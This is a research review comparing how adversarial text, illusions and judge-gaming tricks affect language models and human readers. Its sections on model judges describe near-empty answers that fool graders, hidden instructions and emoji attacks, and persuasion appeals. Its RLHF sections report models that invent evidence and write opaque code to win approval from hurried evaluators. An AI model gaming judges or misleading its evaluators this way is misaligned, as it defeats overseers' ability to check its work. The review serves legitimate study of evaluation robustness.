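They then tuned a separate network to each of 18 new participants and generated images meant to make one person in a pair see, say, a 3 and the other a 7. The share of images that split a pair between the two target digits rose by about 3 percentage points compared with the earlier images. Among those splits, the share in which each person chose their intended digit rose by about 12 points. Models that matched individuals more closely therefore gave somewhat better control over their answers. But these digits had no correct label, so the experiment is about steering people rather than causing mistakes.

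Reznik and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that robustness and similarity to people differ. They produced 1,008 pictures that two robustified networks confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories with no time limit.

Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures built to target it. By comparison, the other viewers' majority answer predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so their agreement with people had to average 50%, but one could have matched people far more often than the other. In a simulation, a network that had the same category boundaries as people agreed with them at least 85.5% of the time, even on pictures built to target it.

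The team also tested 17 robustified networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robustness scores did not agree with people more often.

This is consistent with Gaziv's results. A network may use enough of the same cues as people for perturbations of ordinary photographs to transfer, yet classify more unusual images quite differently. A developer therefore can't infer from a network's robustness score that it makes the same mistakes as people.

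### Which conditions have been tested with readers?

The table compares four conditions that might affect transfer.

| Condition | Evidence from images | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking several models at once | Such perturbations swayed people, but the experiments didn't compare them with attacks on one model | No direct test |
| Time pressure | Brief displays reveal weak effects, but viewing time matters little for strong perturbations | Tested on naturally misleading sentences, but not on adversarial text |
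| Closeness of model and human cues | Changing the guide model had a large effect | A related test asked which of two sentences seemed likelier |
| Discrete words | Does not apply, because pixel values can change gradually | No direct test |

Attacking several models at once should favor cues that the models share, and people may share some of those cues too. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams used this method, but attacks made with a single robustified network later had much larger effects on people. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show which method is better. For text, *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that attacks are hard to transfer between models partly because of how each model splits text into tokens. People don't split text that way, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them.

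The closest evidence from readers comes from Adversarial GLUE, which showed annotators only texts that had fooled several models. Without a comparison group of texts that had fooled only one, nobody can tell whether fooling several made a text more likely to change readers' answers.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, tested how closely language models match people's judgments of text. Their program replaced words in a natural eight-word sentence to make it as improbable as possible for one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original for another. For example, it changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys," which GPT-2 rated less probable than the original and ELECTRA rated at least as probable.

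The researchers then asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. People generally preferred the natural sentence to the altered one, even when the altered sentence had kept its rating from GPT-2, RoBERTa or ELECTRA. Of the nine models tested, these three were the best at predicting people's choices between altered sentences.

Golan and colleagues didn't ask participants what the sentences meant, so their experiment can't show whether anyone misread them. Placing the natural sentence beside the altered one also made the altered one look worse. A closer equivalent of Gaziv's experiment would edit passages to fool either an ordinary language model or one made more robust to attacks, keeping the edits the same size, and then ask readers questions whose answers the passage determines.

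Claims about the effect of using words instead of pixels rest mostly on analogy. Gaziv's team could increase the size of an image perturbation in small steps and watch people's answers change. The nearest equivalent in text is to swap more words, but in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the share of words changed didn't predict how often readers kept the original label.

Discrete words also make it harder to search for an attack, though the lack of a gradient may not be decisive. Reznik and colleagues found their pictures without gradients, by repeatedly generating candidates and moving towards the best ones. But their program could adjust the image generator's inputs by any amount, which isn't possible with words.

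### Sentences that mislead people without an attack

Some sentences mislead people even though nobody optimised them against a model. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives a similar question, which describes the cartoon dog Snoopy as a black and white cat and asks which comic strip he appears in. It cites a 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, who found that people notice the wrong word more often when its meaning is further from the right one, so they are more likely to object to "mouse" than to "cat". People in this kind of experiment are told to answer "wrong" if they spot an error, so the illusion works even on readers who have been warned.

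Zhang, Gibson and Davis describe three more illusions in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023). One is the comparative illusion, a sentence such as "More people have been to Russia than I have." "More people" needs a second number of people for comparison, and "I have" doesn't supply one. Readers tend to accept the sentence at first and then struggle to say what it means. They may take it to mean that other people have been to Russia more often than the speaker has.

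In the depth-charge illusion, readers understand a sentence as the opposite of its literal meaning. The standard example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored," which most people understand as a warning to take every head injury seriously. "No coin is too small to be collected" means that people can collect every coin, however small. By the same grammar, the head injury sentence means that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial.

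Someone who misreads this sentence may still hold a sensible belief about head injuries. Knowing that head injuries are dangerous probably helps cause the mistake, because the literal meaning is so implausible. The misreading is unusual in that it protects the reader from the sentence's bad advice.

The third illusion involves words such as "ever", which usually need a negation in the right part of the sentence. People sometimes accept "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", even though its "no" is in the wrong place to allow "ever".

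As with images, time pressure matters for only some of these illusions. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research found that the "ever" illusion appears only when people must judge quickly or see the sentence word by word. The comparative and depth-charge illusions are strong without such limits.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 sets of sentences for each illusion. They used two measures based on the probability a model gives to each word:

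surprisal of a word = −log₂(probability of the word in its context)

perplexity of a sentence = 2^(average surprisal of its words)

A word that a model gives a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. A model showed an illusion effect if the illusion sentence was less surprising to it than a similar sentence that people reject. Four models and two measures gave eight tests of each illusion. The effect appeared in two tests of the comparative illusion, two of the depth-charge illusion and four of the "ever" illusion, and no model matched people consistently.

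Some sentences also fooled the models but not people. When "never" replaced "no" in the "ever" illusion, people no longer accepted the sentence, but all four models still showed an illusion effect by surprisal. A model could also avoid a human error without understanding the sentence. When the researchers added another negation to depth-charge sentences ("too trivial to not be ignored"), the models preferred the implausible versions to the plausible ones.

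These measures only show how acceptable a sentence is to a model. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 language models the same comprehension questions. Each person answered one question about one test sentence. The table shows average accuracy for several kinds of sentence, with an example of each. For the scores shown, GPT-5 used little reasoning before answering.

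| Example | Question | Correct answer | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3% | 32% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5% | 45% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0% | 83% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3% | 98% |
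| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9% | 100% |

The first two examples are garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misinterpret them at first. A reader assumes that the man hunted the deer, then has to abandon that interpretation on reaching "ran". GPT-5 had much more trouble with these than with the other kinds. Across all seven kinds tested, the larger a model was, the more closely its order of difficulty tended to match people's.

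People's scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary reading. Each word appeared for 400 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond gap, so people couldn't go back over the sentence. They then had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. People scored below the 50% expected from guessing even on the fairly simple sentence type about the banker, which suggests that missed deadlines or inattention lowered the results.

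Some of the "correct" answers are also debatable. The first sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting, so he may have been hunting the deer. Someone who answers that you can't ignore head injuries may be giving sound advice instead of reporting what the sentence says.

The gap between people and GPT-5 on depth-charge sentences is still too large to dismiss. More reasoning also helped GPT-5 with garden-path sentences, raising its score on the deer type by 55 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, wrote much longer chains of reasoning for comparative illusions than for control sentences. This resembles people's difficulty with these illusions, but the length of the reasoning doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the sentences.

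A model may also do well because it recognizes a famous example. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed image-reading language models pictures that resembled famous visual illusions but contained no illusion, such as circles that really were different sizes. Many models wrongly reported an illusion. Similarly, a language model could have learned the standard explanation of the head injury sentence from its training data. Amouyal and colleagues wrote 40 new sets of sentences for most of the types they tested, so familiarity with the sentences is a less likely explanation for their averages.

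If the shared-cue hypothesis is right, a stronger language model may be a worse guide to some human errors. An attacker who searched only for sentences that GPT-5 misreads would miss most depth-charge sentences, including many that people take to mean the opposite of their literal meaning.

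## Do tricks that work on model judges work on human judges?

Some tricks probably work only on model judges, while others also work on people, though often less well. Model judges sometimes accept answers with no content, which a person has no reason to accept. They also respond to cues that can sway people, such as tidy formatting, length and claims of authority. When researchers showed people and models the same altered answers, some models favored lists about as much as people did but favored jargon and vague claims much more.

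### Answers with nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged another model's responses to reasoning problems. The judge was given the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and the model earned a reward each time the judge decided that its response matched the reference. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

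The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, each a stock opening, a punctuation mark or a blank space. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. None of the responses answered a question, so every "yes" from a judge was a mistake.

| Judge | Accepted near-empty responses, on average | Highest rate for any response and collection | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (κ) |
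|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained to resist) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

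Here pₒ is how often the two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judges almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted near-empty responses more than four times as often. A developer who compared the judge with human verdicts only on ordinary answers would have missed this weakness.

The researchers graded the 500 answers themselves and didn't grade the near-empty responses, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 66.8%. A tired grader working through hundreds of answers might accept a few near-empty ones, but an attentive grader seems very unlikely to decide that a colon matches the correct answer.

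The mistake doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. Within the Qwen family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters balanced accuracy and resistance better than those with 32 and 72 billion. When Qwen2.5-72B was shown only the response and the reference answer, without the question, its error rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and checking its own solution against the reference. That can't be the whole explanation, because on general reasoning questions the same change only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

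Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the weakness by adding 20,000 examples to a judge's training data. Each was the first sentence of a solution, labelled as a wrong answer.

### Other attacks that rely on how models read

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey that screened 863 works and selected 45, covers this weakness and several others. Some attacks add short phrases that raise the score a model judge gives, whatever the quality of the text. Others insert emoji that change how a safety judge splits words into tokens, or hide instructions to the judge inside the text it is grading.

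In one study the survey covers, hidden instructions and similar attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time on average against open models, and 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A committee of seven different models reduced the rate to 10–19%. These judges are older than today's leading models, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The survey's table of attacks lists how each study measured success, for example by the rise in a model's score or its rate of false approvals. None of the listed measures tracks changes in human verdicts. The emoji attack exploits no weakness in human readers and only makes the text look odd to them. A person who spotted an instruction to award full marks would probably mark the answer down.

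### Appeals to the grader

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 model judges with appeals that a student might make to a teacher, such as saying that an expert has checked the work or that it took a lot of effort. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to mathematics problems. Each judge scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an appeal.

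The table shows results for four of the judges on six sets of problems, which makes 24 cases for each appeal.

| Appeal | What it suggests | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves recognition | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | The grader has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | The solution fits the grader's own values | 20 | 2.33% |
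| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | The grader is skilled enough to see its merit | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

These effects are small. On a score of 3.6, a rise of 3.55% is about 0.13 points. The largest rise, 8%, took GPT-3.5's average on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant judge, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%.

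The last column also leaves out cases where an appeal failed. Pity lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores on all six sets of problems, by an average of about 1.7%, but the 0.89% excludes those drops. Leaving out the failures makes little difference for consistency, which worked in 22 of 24 cases.

The baseline was a solution without the extra sentence, so some of the rise might come from the added length. But different appeals had quite different effects, and at least one judge gave lower marks to solutions that appealed to pity, so length can't explain the whole pattern.

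Hwang and colleagues suggest that human graders may have learned to discount such tactics, but this is a guess, because all the graders in the experiment were models. An easy test would be to give people the same faulty solutions and see whether the appeals mislead them into giving higher marks. A few appeals would need rewording. One version of the identity appeal, for example, addresses the grader as a model.

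### The same answers before people and models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same pairs of answers. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result back towards a plain version. Because both answers in a pair had been rewritten, the plain version was a fairer control than an untouched original.

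For four of the features, they recruited 300 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored each answer, and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the better answer in each pair.

| Feature exaggerated | How the models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Lists instead of prose | Reward models chose the list about as often as people did |
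| Enthusiastic agreement with the user | People and reward models chose it at similar rates. People did so about half the time, and the general-purpose models 75–85% of the time |
| Technical jargon | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs |
| Many vague claims instead of a few specific ones | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, and the general-purpose models chose vague answers much more often than people did |
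| Length | Models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and both kinds often disagreed with people |

The clearest preference that model and human judges share is for lists, which the models chose 89.5% of the time. The two groups differ most clearly on jargon and vagueness. A reward model predicted people's choices on those pairs less accurately than chance.

The scoring makes the models look somewhat more biased than people. Participants could call a pair a tie, and the analysis counted a tie as not preferring the exaggerated answer. Many people might reasonably call a tie when two answers differ only in length, but a reward model gives each answer a number, so it almost never produces one.

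Most of these pairs also have no correct choice. Someone may prefer a list because it is easier to read, which is a good reason. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also mentions jogging for 30 minutes a day and a fall in the stress hormone cortisol, so a judge who chose it may have been rewarding the extra detail. The models' choice of vague answers is the easiest to call a mistake, because the questions were mostly scientific and called for specifics.

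### Equal rates can hide disagreement

People and models may like a feature equally often without liking it in the same answers. If people and a reward model each chose the list 89.5% of the time but were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on this share of pairs:

2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 0.19

The actual figure was between 13% and 15%. So the reward models and people matched closely on lists mostly because both chose lists nearly every time. On enthusiastic agreement, people chose the exaggerated answer about half the time, so a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on 50% of pairs. The reward models did only a little better, disagreeing on 40.6%.

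High agreement between a model and people is weak evidence that either is judging well, because they may share biases. If both favor lists, they will agree more often even when the list is the worse answer. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, that researchers usually validate model judges against human ratings, which may themselves be a poor measure of quality.

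They also show that people and models are often asked different questions. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies had models rate one summary at a time, from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and one study also used its own definition of fluency. When a model disagrees with people in such a study, the different wording or scale may be the cause.

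### What other people supposedly thought of the answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven kinds of cue on seven model judges, using 4,500 questions. Four kinds left the answer unchanged and added a claim about it, such as that most reviewers had liked or disliked it. The other three edited the answer itself, for example by lengthening it slightly or inserting a plausible citation.

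Unfavorable cues lowered the judges' scores much more than favorable ones raised them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average fall ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The average rise ranged from 0.02 to 0.24, excluding two favorable cues that lowered scores.

Telling Llama-3.1-8B that most reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered the score it gave the answer by about 0.46 points on average, while telling it that most had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56. Saying that the answer had been carefully revised raised the score by about 0.78. It is therefore risky to predict a model's reaction from what would seem persuasive to a person.

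Inserting a citation changed Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of only 0.02 points, although Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which fake citations influenced model judges. Hwang and colleagues had found a larger effect when a solution included a claim that an expert had approved it. Such a claim may have more effect because, unlike a citation, it implies that someone has checked the answer.

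Slightly lengthening an answer also had a modest effect, raising its score by about 0.16 points. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that model judges give longer answers higher scores, but a correlation alone doesn't show bias, because longer answers may be more complete. The same is true of human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite earlier research showing that length correlates with which answers win in preference datasets.

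Xu and colleagues asked people to rate only two kinds of altered answers, those that a model had rewritten to change their length or tone. They used the ratings to check their materials, as in the validity checks on text attacks. The ratings indicated that the rewrites had preserved the quality of the answers.

The study therefore gives no human results for reviewers' opinions, claims of revision or the author's identity. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists further biases in model judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position and for their own output. People may well have versions of these biases. Comparing them would require giving human and model judges the same answers in the same order.

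### Did the models learn these preferences from people?

Developers train many judges on human choices between pairs of answers, so the judges could have learned the biases they share with people from those choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of such biases in 2,500 examples from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

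The list result fits the copying explanation well. Annotators favored lists, the reward models learned to score them higher, and the people recruited for the new experiment also favored them.

Jargon is harder to explain. The lean in the training data was slight, but the reward models strongly preferred jargon in the rewritten pairs. Part of the reason is how researchers count a model's preferences. Reward models commonly use this formula to turn scores into a probability:

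P(answer 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a model learned exactly the preference for jargon in the data and nothing else about jargon. It would score an answer with jargon 0.18 points higher than an otherwise identical one, which corresponds to a 54.4% chance of winning. But the researchers counted any higher score as a preference for that answer, so this model would choose jargon in 100% of pairs. A majority of three annotators with the same preference would choose it in about 57%.

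Some of the reward models' apparent exaggeration would thus remain even if they had learned human preferences exactly. This doesn't explain all of it, because people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. The researchers suggest that people noticed the jargon more once it was isolated. Jargon may also come with real expertise in ordinary answers, so people had less reason to choose it when the rewrite added no expertise, but the models still scored it higher.

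The researchers added pairs to the training data in which the losing answer had the exaggerated feature, then retrained the reward models. On average, the gap between how often people and models chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it rose for lists and for enthusiastic agreement. These results show that changing the training data can weaken a bias, but they don't show that human choices created the bias.

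Xu and colleagues traced the effect of cues inside the judges, but their results don't reveal where the biases came from either. They compared a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) with and without a cue, and extracted a direction v that captured the difference. They then altered the activations h for a new answer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. Adding v to the activations for a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those for a biased answer brought the score back near its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. A model could learn a direction like v from human preferences or from ordinary text.

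Model judges probably didn't learn to accept near-empty answers from human preferences, since no annotator is likely to have preferred a blank space to a solution. Whatever its cause, this weakness gives no reason to expect the same one in people.

### Or do both rely on cues that are usually right?

The rival explanation is that people and models independently use the same sensible shortcuts. A more detailed answer is often better, and a complaint from most reviewers is usually a bad sign. A judge who relies on such cues will do well until someone fakes them. On this account, the models that marked answers down when they were given false reports of unhappy reviewers were using evidence that would have been relevant if true.

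*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests part of this idea on models that judge answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time overall. When the researchers balanced the benchmark so that the more informative answer was worse in half of the pairs, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance.

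A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time on the original benchmark and 50% on the balanced one. The models scored close to both figures. The models may have used the image in some cases, but their accuracy on the original benchmark is little evidence that they did.

The two explanations are compatible. Annotators may choose detailed answers because detail is usually a good sign, and a model trained on their choices may then learn to reward detail for its own sake. But if people use detail only as a shortcut, those with enough time and knowledge to check the answers should stop relying on it when it misleads, whereas a simple liking for detailed answers should persist. Testing hurried and unhurried human judges on the balanced benchmark would help distinguish a shortcut from a liking.

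## What happens when text is optimised to win people's approval?

Text optimised to win people's approval can make them accept more wrong answers, at least when they have too little time to check. The attacks described so far aimed to change a model's output, and any effect on readers was a by-product. The studies in this section used text that a program had optimised to please people or to score highly on a model trained to predict what people like.

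### Training a model on answers that look right

Many developers train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or grade a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to give answers with higher predicted scores.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimising text for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They distinguish between an answer's correctness, the approval it gets from a person with limited time, and the automatic score used in training. If the automatic score favours confident prose, and people also tend to trust confident prose, training will raise people's approval even if the answers are no more correct.

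They used two tasks in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the evaluators' opinions:

- **Reading.** The model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answer. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.
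- **Programming.** The model writes a program, which is correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each time, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. The correlation between this rule and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

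The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. For each task, the evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes per reading question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes per programming question, during which they could run their own tests. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

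| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct, if at all. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. With the earlier answers as controls, the excess error is 18 to 24 points.

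Even before training, the evaluators misjudged the reading answers more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The three-minute time limit must be a large part of the reason. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 255 words a minute, so an evaluator could read a fifth of it at most.

Most evaluators contributed to the increase, not just a few gullible ones. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model's training. They didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes both times on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the later programs. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because only ten people took part and the p-value was 0.049.

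The researchers also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and tested them on 160 of the questions. These models gave more correct answers, and people's acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### What the misleading answers looked like

On the reading task, the trained model often invented evidence. It had done this before training too, but evaluators had found some of that evidence nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

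Real quotations could mislead too. One question was whether the Belphins, beings in a story, are robots or aliens. The trained model wrongly chose aliens and supported its answer with selected lines from the story. An evaluator who checked those lines would have found them in the passage.

The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

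The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

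Unlike readers in the word-substitution studies, these evaluators had to judge whether a text was correct, not just what it meant.

### Was this ordinary training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the evidence is not valid. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received only a question, two answers and an argument. Without the passage, the models couldn't check whether a quotation was real.

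The training code cut each passage off at 482 tokens, so the model received only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to make a guess sound convincing. When the researchers reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

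They then fixed one set-up, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, by giving both models the full passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%.

They also repeated the tests with shortened or missing passages, using the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the choice of model or prompts and may not appear in other systems.

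The original authors told their critics that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because people who evaluate answers also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in earlier research on debate hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which was given part of the passage. A reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

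The paper's defense is reasonable up to a point for the reward model. People with three minutes can't read the whole passage, but they can search it for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The limits on human evaluators also don't explain why the model being trained saw so little of the passage.

The programming task had a milder form of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

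This criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does much less to weaken the finding that such text misleads people, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human experiment or dispute the evaluators' verdicts. If anything, the flawed reading task resembles a deliberate attack, because it rewarded the model for sounding right while giving it little opportunity to answer correctly. Hurried evaluators then accepted many more of its wrong answers.

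### Choosing a convincing error over a correction

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave people a more direct choice between truth and falsehood. Sycophancy here means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief.

Researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that diamonds form from coal. For each one, they told a language model to write a paragraph that would deceive people into believing it. The model produced 4,096 versions, and a preference model picked the best. The preference model, a reward model trained on choices between answers, served as a stand-in for human approval.

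The researchers compared these paragraphs with two kinds of correct response. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the falsehood 95% of the time over a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right." This is weak evidence about its ability to recognize the truth, since a bare correction gives no reasons and is not very helpful. The preference model usually chose a paragraph explaining the error over the falsehood, but it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

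Five crowdworkers then compared each false paragraph with the full explanation, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper describes the share who preferred the falsehood only as "non-negligible".

The workers were judging a response to someone else's belief, so simple flattery is unlikely to explain their choices. Some may have failed to tell which paragraph was right. But the researchers asked which response was better, not which was true, so a worker could have chosen a paragraph for its writing even if she doubted its claims. The list of misconceptions is also imperfect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may be true, and the hardest group includes the claim that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing", which is at least partly an opinion.

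The preference model can also fail to choose a truthful answer when one is available. The researchers again told a model to deceive and collected 4,096 of its responses to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of these sets included at least one truthful response, but the Claude 2 preference model picked a truthful one only about 25% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 human choices between pairs of responses to see whether such preferences come from people. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected the choice. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but truthfulness helped too.

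Later work suggests that the link between approval and falsehood is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the chosen responses in three collections of human preferences were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also describes two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets, and the other found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

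A general liking for agreement would therefore explain most of these choices poorly. Agreement, like detail, may instead be a cue that is usually right.

### Persuading someone is not the same as misleading them

The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against human persuaders. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the average change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

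| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also found that factual detail was a main source of AI persuasion.

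A policy proposal has no correct rating. Someone whose rating moves from 40 to 54 after she learns accurate facts about the proposal has changed her mind for a good reason. Persuasion can also correct errors, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems talked people both into and out of conspiracy beliefs. Conversely, someone can be misled without being persuaded, if she believes an invented statistic but doesn't change her opinion of the policy.

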